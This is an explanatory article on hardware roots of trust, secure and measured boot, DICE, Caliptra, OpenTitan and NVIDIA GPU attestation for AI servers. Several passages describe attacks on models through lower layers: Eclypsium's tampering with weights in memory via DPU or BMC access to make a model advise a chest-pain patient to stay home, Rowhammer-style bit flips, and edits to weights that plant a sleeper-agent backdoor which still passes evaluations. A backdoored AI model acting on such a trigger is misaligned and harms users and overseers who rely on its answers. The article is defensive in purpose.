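# Hardware roots of trust for AI systems: checking, updating and revoking firmware, chips and models

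## What lies beneath an AI model, and why it has to be checked

A hardware root of trust is a small part of a computer chip that a machine's other security checks depend on. It typically consists of a small amount of read-only code and a secret or key fingerprint that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. Engineers assume that it behaves correctly, because nothing beneath it can check it. Starting from this root, a machine can check its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a device's hardware), then its operating system, and it can give a remote party signed evidence of what it loaded.

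Phones and laptops had hardware roots of trust long before AI servers became a concern. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022), a report from the European standards body ETSI, already treated them as part of AI security. Someone who controls the machine a model runs on can change the model's answers, and the reader will probably not notice. Checking the machine once is not enough, because firmware turns out to have flaws, keys leak and companies withdraw models. The same mechanism therefore has to accept new versions and reject old ones.

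### The parts of an AI server

In a data-centre AI server, the central processor (CPU) runs the operating system and the program that receives users' requests. The graphics processing units (GPUs), often eight to a machine, do the model's arithmetic, and each has its own memory. When the operator starts a model, the CPU reads the model's weights from storage and copies them into GPU memory, where they stay while the model runs.

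The research organisation RAND defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are stored as very large files of numbers. An operator can keep those files encrypted on disk, but the machine has to decrypt them before a GPU can compute with them. Without further protection, whoever controls the host can generally read the decrypted weights. A trusted execution environment reduces this risk by using hardware to isolate an area of memory that the host's operator and operating system should be unable to read or alter.

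The same server contains two more computers that most users never hear of. One is the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. The chip maker NVIDIA puts its BlueField DPUs in every compute node of its newest AI systems to handle networking and run security services separately from the host. A DPU can also have direct memory access, which lets it read or write the server's main memory without going through the CPU. NVIDIA's monitoring software, DOCA Argus, uses this access to inspect parts of the host's memory for signs of intrusion.

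The other is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to manage the server remotely. HD Moore's slides for the security conference Black Hat (2026) describe it as a separate machine, with its own processor, memory, flash storage, Linux system and user accounts. It has power even when the server is off, and the host's security software does not run on it. On some boards, the designer chose, years before anyone planned the network, to have the BMC share a network port with the server. A firewall rule written for the server then also applies to the BMC.

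Administrators need a BMC's powers to reconfigure servers, monitor hardware and install firmware. But NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own attack researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from data centres and built nine working exploits.

A server's CPU, GPUs, DPU and BMC each start from their own firmware, as do its drives and other small devices. Eclypsium, a security firm that sells tools for verifying this equipment, counts dozens of components and thousands of binaries (compiled programs) in each server. The firm has an interest in a high count, but its figures seem plausible.

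### Four parties who do not want the same thing

The chip maker designs the processors and signs much of their firmware, so everyone else depends on its keys. The server operator, often a cloud company, owns the machines, has physical access to them and controls the BMCs. It wants to keep the machines running and install updates on its own timetable. The model provider trained the model and fears that someone will steal or alter the weights, especially when they run in another company's data center. The customer sends in questions and data, and wants to keep them private and to get the model it is paying for.

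One company can hold several of these roles. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs data centres and trains models. The difficult cases arise when different companies hold the roles, because the operator then has technical power over things that belong to the others.

Lee, Drean and colleagues at Microsoft Research, MIT and Princeton write that companies and governments with confidential data usually have to rent hardware for training and fine-tuning because they need so much of it. The software involved is also too large and changes too fast for them to establish trust in it themselves. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* says customers no longer accept the cloud operator's responsibility as enough and expect continuous remote proof. Attestation provides that proof through a signed statement of a device's identity and what it has loaded. The Trusted Computing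 Group writes standards for attestation, so its account may reflect what it hopes customers will expect as much as what they expect now.

The operator also has reason to distrust its tenants, and has to protect both the machine and other tenants from them. Cyber Security News reported on a July 2026 NVIDIA bulletin about a flaw in software for the BlueField-3 DPU. A tenant with few privileges, inside a rented virtual machine, could send a crafted message that made the DPU's software write data to memory it should not touch.

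### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Four cryptographic tools recur in everything that follows.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. Finding two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash would take roughly 2^128 attempts by the best general method, far more than any computer could make. Comparing two files' hashes therefore amounts to comparing the files themselves, and 256 bits are enough to identify a model of several hundred gigabytes.

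To create a digital signature, the signer computes a file's hash and combines it with a private key, which stays secret. Anyone may have the matching public key and use it to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a guide for its DPUs, compares the start-up check to a security gate that lets code run only if it has a valid signature. The signature shows who approved the code, but the code may still have flaws.

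A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain company or device. The signer is usually the holder of another key, which has its own certificate. Certificates linked this way form a certificate chain, which ends at a root certificate that the checking party has decided in advance to accept.

A server could pass a check on Monday, load altered firmware on Tuesday and resend Monday's report, which would still carry a genuine signature. To prevent this, the checking party sends a new nonce (a random number used only once) with each request, and the device has to sign it together with its report. Monday's report would contain the wrong nonce, so the check would fail.

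### The argument for starting in hardware

The case for a hardware anchor comes down to four steps.

1. A model's output depends on its weights and on the code that runs them.
2. Layers below the operating system can change both.
3. Software cannot reliably report on a layer that controls it.
4. So a chain of checks has to begin in something that software cannot change, which in practice means hardware.

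A model's outputs depend on its weights, and flipping a single bit can greatly change a weight. Many models store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which five bits hold an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes a weight of 0.5 to 32,768. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, an attack that flips bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The researchers found that one flip in a weight's exponent could massively reduce a model's accuracy.

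An operator might well notice such crude damage, but a more careful edit could escape notice. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Microsoft researchers found that editing ten neurons could be enough to make a model run an attacker's command when a certain trigger appeared, while it still passed all evaluations. Microsoft has not seen the technique in real attacks, and Kevin Kirkwood, a security officer quoted by ITPro, thinks the "sleeper agent" framing goes further than the evidence. If an attacker alters the weights before the model provider approves and hashes them, every later hash will match, so hardware checks can establish that a machine loaded the approved model but not that the model is sound.

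Researchers have demonstrated several ways to reach a model's weights and code from the layers beneath it. *Penetrating Machine Learning Servers*, an academic paper, describes how vulnerabilities in a BMC can lead to full control of the host's operating system and access to its memory. In *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, Schneier (2026) reports on GeForge, an attack that corrupts a GPU's memory tables to gain unrestricted control of the host. The researchers demonstrated it on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and said that a workstation card was also vulnerable.

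A server's input-output memory management unit limits which memory addresses each device can reach. A DPU confined this way cannot rewrite a model stored outside those addresses. But the operating system and boot firmware set the limits, so the protection is only as good as that software, which also needs to be checked.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that software cannot reliably report on its own foundations. Suppose a security program checks a file by hashing it. The program has to get the bytes from the operating system, and an intruder who controls the operating system can supply the old, clean bytes and run something else. NVIDIA likewise notes that conventional security software shares its resources with the system it protects, and that an intruder on that system can disable or evade it. Such software still catches many intruders because many are careless, but it cannot be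 relied on to catch the rest.

NVIDIA's remedy is to put the monitor on the DPU, out of the host's reach. This helps, but the DPU can itself be attacked. In the conference talk *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael call the DPU a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer". They bypassed secure boot on a BlueField-3, installed what they describe as the first known DPU bootkit (malicious code that loads ahead of the operating system), and used it to attack the host's memory. The DPU therefore has to be checked too, as does whatever checks it.

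The chain of checks has to start somewhere, and a hardware anchor starts it at a part that no intruder can rewrite remotely. In the start-up process that NVIDIA documents for BlueField, permanent code in the chip hashes a public key and compares the result with a value held in fuses, which the maker sets once. Code verified with that key then checks the next piece of code, and so on. The anchor is built into the chip for practical reasons. A technician with a trusted disk could do the same job, but not for a hundred thousand machines at every restart. The drawback is that a mistake in the permanent code cannot be corrected.

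### Eclypsium's demonstration

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a report showing what control of the lower layers can do to a model. The firm's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes the report as joint work with NVIDIA on a compromise that traditional security controls would not detect. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), a CNN story carried by Scripps News, gave the fullest public account of the results.

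The researchers altered two answers on an NVIDIA computing platform. In one test, they tampered remotely with a model's weights and greatly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the model told a user who asked about chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw nothing unusual.

According to Scripps News, the attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to either a DPU or a BMC, and certain security configurations have to be disabled. The attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory from the DPU. These conditions make the attack harder, but they are plausible. Moore had disclosed several BMC vulnerabilities that same summer, and the story describes them as a way into such systems.

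NVIDIA replied that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. It added that strong memory access protections can block the path. Eclypsium answered that the effect of such controls depends on how operators configure and use them, which is compatible with NVIDIA's statement. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings at CNN's request, called the attacks fundamentally the same as any other attack through direct memory access and saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, the other outside reviewer, agreed that the path was general and said that solutions had to start much deeper in the stack.

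The work applied an old technique to a fairly new target. The two companies' statements don't show how many working servers have the protections switched on, and only surveys of deployed machines can settle that. Neither company is neutral. Eclypsium sells verification tools and, as Eclypsium (2025) announced, belongs to NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. NVIDIA sells DPUs as a security product. NDTV's *Amid AI Agents Going Rogue, Nvidia Launches New Security 'Kill Switch'* describes Sentry, a monitor for AI agents that runs on the same BlueField line. Two outsiders found the work credible, which is stronger evidence for it than either company's account.

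Some of the report is projection. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the report's warning that a subtle change could bias a model towards "weakening certificate validation" or choosing unsafe software components. The two altered answers make that plausible, but making a model write subtly insecure code is harder than making it give a wrong answer to a chosen question.

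The demonstration also shows a limit of the argument for hardware anchors. A change made in memory doesn't alter the file on disk, so if the server hashed the weights while loading them, that hash would still match the file after the attack. A hardware anchor can help earlier and less directly, by providing evidence that the DPU and BMC started with approved firmware and, where the evidence covers settings, that the memory protections were on.

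### An operator who trusts its own machines

An operator might object that it doesn't need these checks because it bought the servers, employs the staff and keeps the management network separate, so it already knows what its machines are running. NVIDIA makes a similar assumption by default. Its *DPU Mode Installation* states that a new BlueField treats the host as trusted, and that the user must later disable an interface through which the host can reach the DPU.

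The objection is a good one when applied to remote proof. Attestation exists to convince a second party, and a company that owns the servers, trained the model and is its only user has no second party to convince. Its administrators may even control the list of approved firmware, in which case a dishonest administrator could add an altered version and it would pass every check.

It fails for attackers who are not on the staff. In Eclypsium's 2019 Cloudborne research, malicious code in a BMC's firmware survived both a reinstallation of the operating system and the handover of a rented server from one customer to the next. Cyber Security News (2026) lists a flaw in widely used BMC software from the company AMI that let attackers bypass the login remotely. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, reportedly the first BMC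 flaw there. An operator with honest staff could have had that flaw on every server it owned. Such an operator still benefits from start-up checks that refuse altered firmware, even if it never sends anyone a signed report.

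## What a hardware root of trust is and how it starts a machine

A root of trust is the few parts of a chip that everyone has to assume work correctly. An operator relies on them to make its servers refuse altered firmware, and a customer relies on them for remote proof that the firmware is unaltered. The name refers to the root's position beneath every other check and doesn't imply that it is well made. If a root of trust misbehaves, those checks become worthless, and no other part of the machine can detect the failure.

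Engineers differ on what a root of trust includes. Arm's *Platform Security Model 1.1* (2023), a framework from a company that designs processors, includes some firmware as well as hardware. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a document from Google's project for embedded software, defines hardware more strictly, as anything that nobody can change after manufacture, including program code in read-only memory. The stricter definition better fits the case for starting in hardware, because something else has to check any firmware that can be changed.

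A hardware root of trust sits inside the device and includes a secret, whereas the root certificate at the end of a certificate chain is a public file that the checking party keeps on its own computer. The manufacturer links the two in the factory by signing a certificate for a key that the device has derived from its secret.

### The jobs of a root of trust

People use the one name for several jobs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open root of trust for data-centre chips, separates them, taking the last three from guidelines by the US standards institute NIST:

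- Measurement means hashing code and configuration before the machine uses them, and keeping the result where later software cannot change it.
- Identity means holding a secret unique to the device and signing with keys derived from it.
- Update means authenticating new firmware, and changes to critical data, before the device accepts them.
- Detection means finding firmware or data that has become corrupt.
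- Recovery means restoring good firmware after corruption, or when an administrator orders it.

One component can do all of these jobs, or a designer can divide them among several. Axiado, which sells control chips for servers, uses Caliptra for measurement and identity, and a block of its own design for update and recovery. Caliptra measures that block's firmware.

CHIPS Alliance kept update and recovery out of Caliptra's core, reasoning that an attacker with physical access can defeat them wherever they run. Such an attacker can clip wires to the board's flash memory and overwrite the firmware, or cut the power. Forging a measurement is harder because it requires a signature from a key inside the chip. This reasoning is sound for physical attacks, but the location of the update check matters a good deal against a remote attacker, who can defeat a check that runs on a BMC by compromising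 the BMC. Version 2 of Caliptra offers both update and recovery.

### What the silicon contains

The first part is the boot ROM, which holds code that the manufacturer builds into the chip's circuitry. The first instructions that run after power-on therefore stay the same for the life of the device.

One-time-programmable fuses hold values that the maker or owner has to set later. Each bit can change state only once. Makers typically use fuses to store a hash of the public key used to verify firmware, because fuses take up space and keys can be large. ML-DSA-87, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, has public keys of 2,592 bytes, 54 times the size of a SHA-384 hash. The firmware file contains the full key. Other fuses record whether the chip is still in manufacturing, and some hold the version counters used to block old firmware.

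Boot code and key fingerprints can be identical in a million chips, so a forger could run the same code in an emulator and report whatever measurements the customer wants. The emulator would lack the third part, the unique device secret. Pigweed requires this secret to have at least 256 bits of full randomness, and software that anyone can change must never have access to it.

Caliptra takes this rule quite far. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, the fuses hold the secret only in encrypted form. When the chip starts from cold, dedicated circuits decrypt the secret, derive the first identity from it and immediately clear it. The derived keys stay in a key vault, and even the ROM refers to them by slot without reading their values. For its most valuable secrets, the design assumes an attacker who already controls all the changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's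 own firmware.

CHIPS Alliance sets out the limits of the assumption of correct behaviour. Its threat model includes voltage and clock glitches, electromagnetic probing, temperature and sound, as long as the attacker leaves the chip's package closed. It excludes opening the package and probing the circuits. The factory is another weak point, because anyone who generates the secret outside the chip could keep a copy. Caliptra 2 allows the chip to generate the secret with its own random number generator, receive it from an external machine, or mix the two. If the chip generates the secret itself, no outside party has to hold it, but the buyer still has to trust that the factory used that option.

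### Refusing code and recording it

A machine with these parts can start in two ways, which people often confuse. In secure boot, each stage runs the next only if it has a valid signature and has not been revoked. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next, stores the hash and then runs that next stage whatever the hash is. Arm treats the two as having separate goals, with secure boot meant to run only authorised software and measured boot meant to prove a device's state to others.

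Secure boot works without any outside party, but it gives a remote customer no evidence of what the machine started. Measured boot produces that evidence but does not by itself stop any firmware from running. Caliptra's start-up sequence combines the two. Each piece of firmware fetches the next, authenticates it, measures it and only then executes it.

The record needs protection from the code it describes. The usual keeper is a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that the Trusted Computing Group specifies. It holds a set of registers, 24 on a typical PC or server, that software can extend but cannot overwrite. Extending a register means replacing its value like this:

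new = H(old || H(component))

H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine resets. After three stages, it holds a single value that depends on all three components and their order.

As a toy example, suppose a hash is a two-digit number, and H divides its input by 97 and keeps the remainder. The firmware has the digest 12, the boot loader 34 and the operating system 56. An attacker then changes the boot loader, and its digest becomes 35.

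| Stage | Register, clean start | Register, altered loader |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware (12) | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 |
| Boot loader (34, altered 35) | 1234 → 70 | 1235 → 71 |
| Operating system (56) | 7056 → 72 | 7156 → 75 |

The operating system is the same in both columns, but the final value is 75 instead of the 72 a verifier expects. The loading order also affects the value, so loading the genuine operating system before the genuine boot loader would leave 19 in the register.

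The altered loader cannot repair the record, because the previous stage measured the loader before it ran. When the attacker's code takes control, the register already holds 71, and the code can only extend it further. With the toy hash, the attacker could still easily defeat this protection by adding a third component with the digest 53, which would turn 71 into 72. With SHA-256, finding such a value would take about 2^256 guesses.

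The record is only as trustworthy as the first code that takes measurements. If an attacker replaced that code, the new code could send the TPM 12, 34 and 56 regardless of what was about to run, and the register would still hold the expected 72. The TPM cannot detect this, because it never reads the firmware and only combines the digests it receives. So although the TPM is the root of trust for storing and reporting the record, a server also needs a root of trust for measurement outside the TPM, normally in the main processor's boot ROM or in firmware that this ROM has verified.

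### A separate chip, a block or a program

A discrete TPM is a separate chip, soldered to the board or plugged into it. Its maker can design it solely for security, an outside laboratory can evaluate it separately, and the server's owner can replace it. Its weak point is the wiring that connects it to the rest of the machine. Someone with access to the board can use the TPM's reset pin to zero its registers while the main processor keeps running, then feed in digests of clean firmware. CHIPS Alliance says a reasonably skilled person can also get past any separate chip that checks firmware by inserting a device on the flash memory's wires. Such a device could return the approved firmware when the security chip reads the memory and altered firmware when the processor does.

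An integrated root of trust is a block inside the main chip, so no exposed wire connects the two. A physical attacker has to tamper with the silicon itself, which CHIPS Alliance considers much harder. But the block shares the main chip's schedule, factory and mistakes, and an owner cannot swap it out. NVIDIA's attestation guide calls the two arrangements "external" and "internal" roots of trust.

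A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected mode of the main processor, or on a small security processor in the same chip, and answers the same commands as a discrete TPM. It costs almost nothing and has no external bus to tap. But it is changeable code that depends on a root of trust beneath it, so it can only be as trustworthy as the ROM that verified it and the isolation around it. It would not count as hardware under Pigweed's strict usage.

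A server can use several of these together. According to ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, Microsoft is working on Project Kirkland, an open-source effort to secure the link between a processor's internal root of trust and a discrete TPM. This would let a server keep the separate chip without leaving that link exposed.

### DICE: different firmware, different keys

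A TPM signs its registers with the same key whatever firmware is running, and altered firmware shows up in the register values it signs. Drives, network cards and other small devices may have no room for a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) suits them better. It ties the keys themselves to the firmware and needs only a device secret, a little boot code and a way to lock the secret until the next reset.

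The boot ROM combines the device secret with the measurement of the first firmware. The result is a new secret, and the ROM passes it to that firmware. The firmware does the same for the stage after it:

secret[1] = KDF(device secret, measurement[1])

secret[n+1] = KDF(secret[n], measurement[n+1])

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that turns a secret and another input into a new secret. The structure is the same as the TPM register's, except that the starting value and every intermediate value are secret. In the toy arithmetic, if the device secret is 41, the firmware receives 38, the boot loader 51 and the operating system 15. If an attacker has altered the boot loader, it receives 52 and the operating system receives 18. The altered loader would need the firmware's secret, 38, to obtain 51, but the firmware erased or locked that secret before handing over control.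 On another chip with a device secret of 42, the same clean software would give the operating system 42 instead of 15.

Each stage also turns its secret into a public and private key pair, and uses the private key to sign a certificate for the next stage's public key. The chain of certificates starts with one that the manufacturer issued. If the boot loader has been altered, the unaltered firmware beneath it still signs a genuine certificate, but for a different key and with the altered loader's measurement. The altered loader can therefore still run under DICE, but it can't pass for the approved one.

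Designers choose what goes into the measurement. Pigweed lists five inputs: the code, its configuration, the authority whose keys approve it, the operating mode (such as normal, debug or recovery) and an optional hidden value. Including the configuration is very important because a chip with approved firmware can still leak everything in it if its debug port is open.

A device that encrypts its disk with a key that changes with the firmware can no longer decrypt the disk after the next legitimate update. To avoid this, Pigweed derives two secrets at each stage. The attestation secret depends on all five inputs. The sealing secret, which is for encrypting data, leaves out the code and the configuration, so it survives an update. However, hostile code started under the same authority and in the same mode would receive the same sealing secret. Pigweed therefore warns that sealing works well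 only with some form of secure boot, so DICE does not replace secure boot for protecting data.

The scheme helps a machine recover after a break-in. If an attacker exploits a bug in a running stage and copies its secret, the maker's fix changes the stage's measurement, so the stage receives a new secret at the next restart. The attacker cannot compute the new secret from the stolen one. This works only if the stages beneath were intact, because an attacker who has copied an earlier stage's secret can derive every later one, for any firmware. An attacker who has the device secret can impersonate the device completely.

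### Caliptra, a shared design for data-centre chips

Most chip makers have built their own root of trust and kept the design private, so a cloud company using ten kinds of chip had to trust ten designs it couldn't inspect. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA set up Caliptra in 2022 to replace these private designs with one block whose circuit design, ROM and firmware anyone can read. Caliptra began at the Open Compute Project, where companies share data-centre hardware designs, and is now hosted by the CHIPS Alliance.

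Anyone may contribute to Caliptra after signing a licence agreement, and anyone may build the block into a chip. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* slides, a technical committee of the four founding companies settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and controls project governance and trademark licensing. If each company has one vote, any three can carry a decision over the fourth's objection. Companies that buy these chips in bulk are well represented on the committee, but smaller operators and model providers have no seat.

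The block is small compared with the chips it goes into. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) gives a total of 1,640,145 logic gates, plus 585 kilobytes of working memory. That comes to about 35 million transistors, on GPUs that have 80 billion or more. Cryptographic hardware takes up about 62% of the logic, and Adams Bridge, the accelerator for post-quantum cryptography, accounts for nearly a third of all the gates.

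Caliptra derives its identity according to DICE but uses its own names for the stages. The device secret yields the initial device identity, which the chip maker certifies in the factory and nobody can renew. Caliptra then mixes in any random bits the owner has added to produce the local device identity. The next key depends on the hash of the first changeable code and on the chip's security state, and the one after that depends on the hash of the runtime firmware. One of the certificates carries a digest covering the life-cycle stage, the debug lock and the hashes of the keys that approved the firmware. This digest will therefore differ between two chips with identical firmware if someone has unlocked debugging on only one of them.

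The owner's random bits guard against a thief who copied the device secret before the machine arrived. The owner writes them into fuses, which have two 16-byte slots for this purpose, and after the next restart the chip has a local identity that the thief cannot compute. The first registration is still vulnerable, because the only cryptographic evidence that the new key is genuine is a signature by the initial identity, and a thief with the device secret can produce that too. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges this and asks owners to protect registration against remote impostors by other means. Registering new machines over a direct cable before they join any network would help, for example.

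### From version 1 to version 2

In version 1, Caliptra recorded the start-up while the main chip's own ROM controlled it. The main ROM loads Caliptra's firmware, which Caliptra's ROM authenticates, measures and starts. Each stage of the main chip's firmware then sends Caliptra a hash of the next stage before running that stage. Until its own firmware is running, Caliptra can hold at most eight measurements. If the main chip sends more, the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next cold restart, which is better than signing an incomplete record. This arrangement, now called passive mode, depends on the main ROM to send correct hashes, so the root of trust for the whole chip consists of both ROMs.

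Version 2 keeps that mode and adds another, subsystem mode, in which Caliptra itself is the root of trust for the chip and decides what runs:

1. Power-on logic starts two ROMs, Caliptra's and that of a small controller for firmware specific to the chip.
2. When Caliptra's ROM is ready, a component on the board, typically something like a BMC, streams Caliptra's firmware to it. The ROM authenticates the firmware, measures it and starts it.
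3. The same component streams a manifest for the rest of the chip, and Caliptra authenticates and measures that too.
4. The small controller's firmware arrives next. Caliptra authorises it and lets the controller run it.
5. The controller fetches the remaining firmware and asks Caliptra to authorise each piece.

In the second step, the firmware passes through the BMC, which is not secure. An intruder on the BMC can withhold the firmware and keep the chip from starting, but cannot get unsigned code past the ROM.

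Caliptra's roadmap slides date version 1.0, with identity, measurement and attestation, to February 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025. Version 2.0 added secure boot, recovery and post-quantum ML-DSA signatures, which Caliptra uses alongside conventional signatures in each certificate. Post-quantum signatures are urgent for a root of trust because a server chip may be in use for many years and nobody can add a new algorithm to its ROM. Version 2.0 also protects the integrity of a new chip's certificate request to its maker. With version 1.0 alone, an intermediary in the supply chain could submit its own request and obtain a genuine certificate for a fake device. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in October 2025, with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for establishing shared keys, and key management for self-encrypting drives.

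It is harder to establish which chips contain Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* project page lists CPUs, GPUs, DPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) as intended targets. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, Microsoft, 2025) claims "broad adoption" but names no product. Kelly's slides describe a security chip in all new Azure servers in 2025, but that chip is the Azure Integrated HSM, Microsoft's own key store.

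The products named as supporting Caliptra are chips that manage servers. ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, reports that the AST2700, a new BMC chip from ASPEED, includes Caliptra. The emulator project QEMU has a repository with boot code for the AST2700, and that code handles a Caliptra manifest. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its control chips. The evidence for AI accelerators is much thinner. AMD is a founder of Caliptra, but its list of MI400 GPU features (AMD, 2026) includes secure boot without mentioning Caliptra. ABI Research expected adoption to speed up in 2026 but noted that none of the vendors it discussed had yet announced a product line. None of these sources confirms Caliptra in an AI accelerator that is already shipping. Some may include it, since a maker can do so without advertising it, but a buyer who needs it should ask for written confirmation.

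### OpenTitan, the open chip that has shipped

OpenTitan is the other large open design, and it has a clearer record. Google started it, and the non-profit company lowRISC maintains it. Nuvoton manufactures its first product, a discrete security chip. In March 2026 Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced the first commercial use, in Chromebooks. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow* identifies the first models as two modest laptops, the Dell Chromebook 11 CC11260 and its 2-in-1 version. Google also said it was preparing the chip for its data centres and expected to deploy it there later in 2026.

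The chip supports secure boot with SLH-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme that relies only on hash functions. Google is working on a second generation that will use ML-DSA and ML-KEM. A server could use both OpenTitan and Caliptra, since OpenTitan is a chip for the board and Caliptra is a block inside a processor. Engineers are also adapting circuit designs from OpenTitan for Caliptra. OpenTitan also has an integrated version, Darjeeling, which the company Rivos sent to manufacture in October 2025, according to OpenTitan's timeline.

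Both projects argue that openness makes a root of trust more credible because outsiders can look for mistakes and repeat the tests. Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run on OpenTitan every night and that test coverage is above 90%. Microsoft hired NCC Group (2023) to audit Caliptra's design before its first release. Secrecy protects a flawed design only until someone reverse-engineers it, and by then the flaw may be in the ROM of every chip sold.

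Nobody can easily check that a chip matches its published design, so buyers have to trust that the factory built that design. With software, a person who has the source code can compile it and compare the result with the copy on the computer. Caliptra's specification also leaves physical countermeasures, analogue parts and factory integration to each chip maker. These account for much of a chip's resistance to glitches and probing, so two chips with the same open code could differ widely in how well they protect their secrets. A buyer therefore learns more from tests on finished silicon than from tests on the design. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes such work, carried out with Google and lowRISC, and Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that it led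 to several hardening measures.

### Signed but flawed, harmless but unsigned

Suppose a maker signs a version of GPU firmware, and a year later a researcher finds a bug in it that lets an intruder take control. The signature is still valid, so secure boot runs the firmware. The hash still matches the one the maker published, so measured boot produces a record that any verifier using last year's list of approved hashes will accept. DICE gives the firmware its usual keys, and an intruder who exploits the bug after start-up can sign with them.

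Every mechanism has worked as designed, because each only identifies code, without evaluating it. Nothing changes until someone supplies new information from outside. For secure boot, that means raising the minimum version that the device accepts, and for measured boot, it means removing the old hash from the verifier's list. Measured boot itself only keeps a record, and whoever reads that record decides whether the machine passes.

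Suppose a cloud company compiles its own BMC firmware from public source code and removes an unused remote login feature. The result is probably safer than the original, but it has a new hash and no signature from the maker, so secure boot refuses to run it. Measured boot runs it and records an unfamiliar value, which the company can add to its own list if it does the checking itself. Arm allows for unauthorised software that cannot compromise the device's security, but a boot ROM can only check whose key signed a program, not whether the program is harmless.

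The two open designs differ in who holds that key. Caliptra's own firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the owner, so the owner can block an update but can't run its own version without the vendor's approval. Google presents OpenTitan's ownership transfer as a move away from such co-signing, so that an owner controls its own updates. That suits an operator who distrusts the maker, but it is less suitable for a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator can approve any firmware it likes. Caliptra includes a hash of the owner's keys in the certificate for its first changeable code, so the customer can see which owner approved the firmware before deciding whether to send any data.

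## How a remote party checks a server with GPUs

A remote customer cannot inspect a server's registers, so somebody has to collect the measurements, sign them, compare them with approved values and report the result. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out an architecture that divides this work into roles, called Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS), for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The document is informational, so compliance is optional, but NVIDIA's GPU attestation follows it.

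### Evidence, reference values and verdicts

The attester is the machine being checked. It produces evidence, mainly signed measurements. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, applies a policy and issues a verdict, which RATS calls an attestation result. The relying party acts on the verdict, for example by sending a confidential prompt or releasing the key to an encrypted model.

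Evidence records what a machine loaded, and it can be accurate even if the machine loaded malware. Reference values record what someone, usually the firmware's maker, approved in advance. The verifier compares the two to reach a verdict. A failed check may therefore mean that the machine loaded altered firmware, or only that it loaded a new release whose reference values the verifier doesn't have yet.

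The relying party also has its own policy. Birkholz and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a quality of the other machine, and trust as a choice someone makes after learning about it. If the verdict is that the GPU is genuine but has last year's driver, a hospital might refuse to use it, while a student might use it anyway.

NVIDIA fills most of the roles in this check. It makes the GPU and, according to its *Architecture Overview*, runs one service that distributes reference values, another that acts as verifier and a third that reports whether certificates are still valid. Customers can run the verifier software themselves instead of using NVIDIA's service, but the reference values and certificates still come from NVIDIA.

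### One check of an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode the GPU shuts the host out of most of its memory and encrypts its traffic with a confidential virtual machine (a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment). The virtual machine should check the GPU before sending it any weights or prompts. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the check on an H100. In outline, it goes like this:

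1. The verifier software generates a nonce, and the NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine passes it to the GPU.
2. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
3. The verifier assembles a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the two lowest, for its attestation key and its device identity. The driver supplies the other three, which end at NVIDIA's root.
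4. The verifier checks each link in the chain, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and then checks the signature on the report.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver version and that GPU firmware version, checks NVIDIA's signature on both files and compares the measurements with them.
6. The verifier issues its verdict as a list of claims.

The driver and the GPU exchange these messages using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard protocol that lets one component of a computer authenticate another, request signed measurements from it and agree on encryption keys with it.

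In the third step, the verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled the driver could supply a false root and a chain of false certificates that would pass verification.

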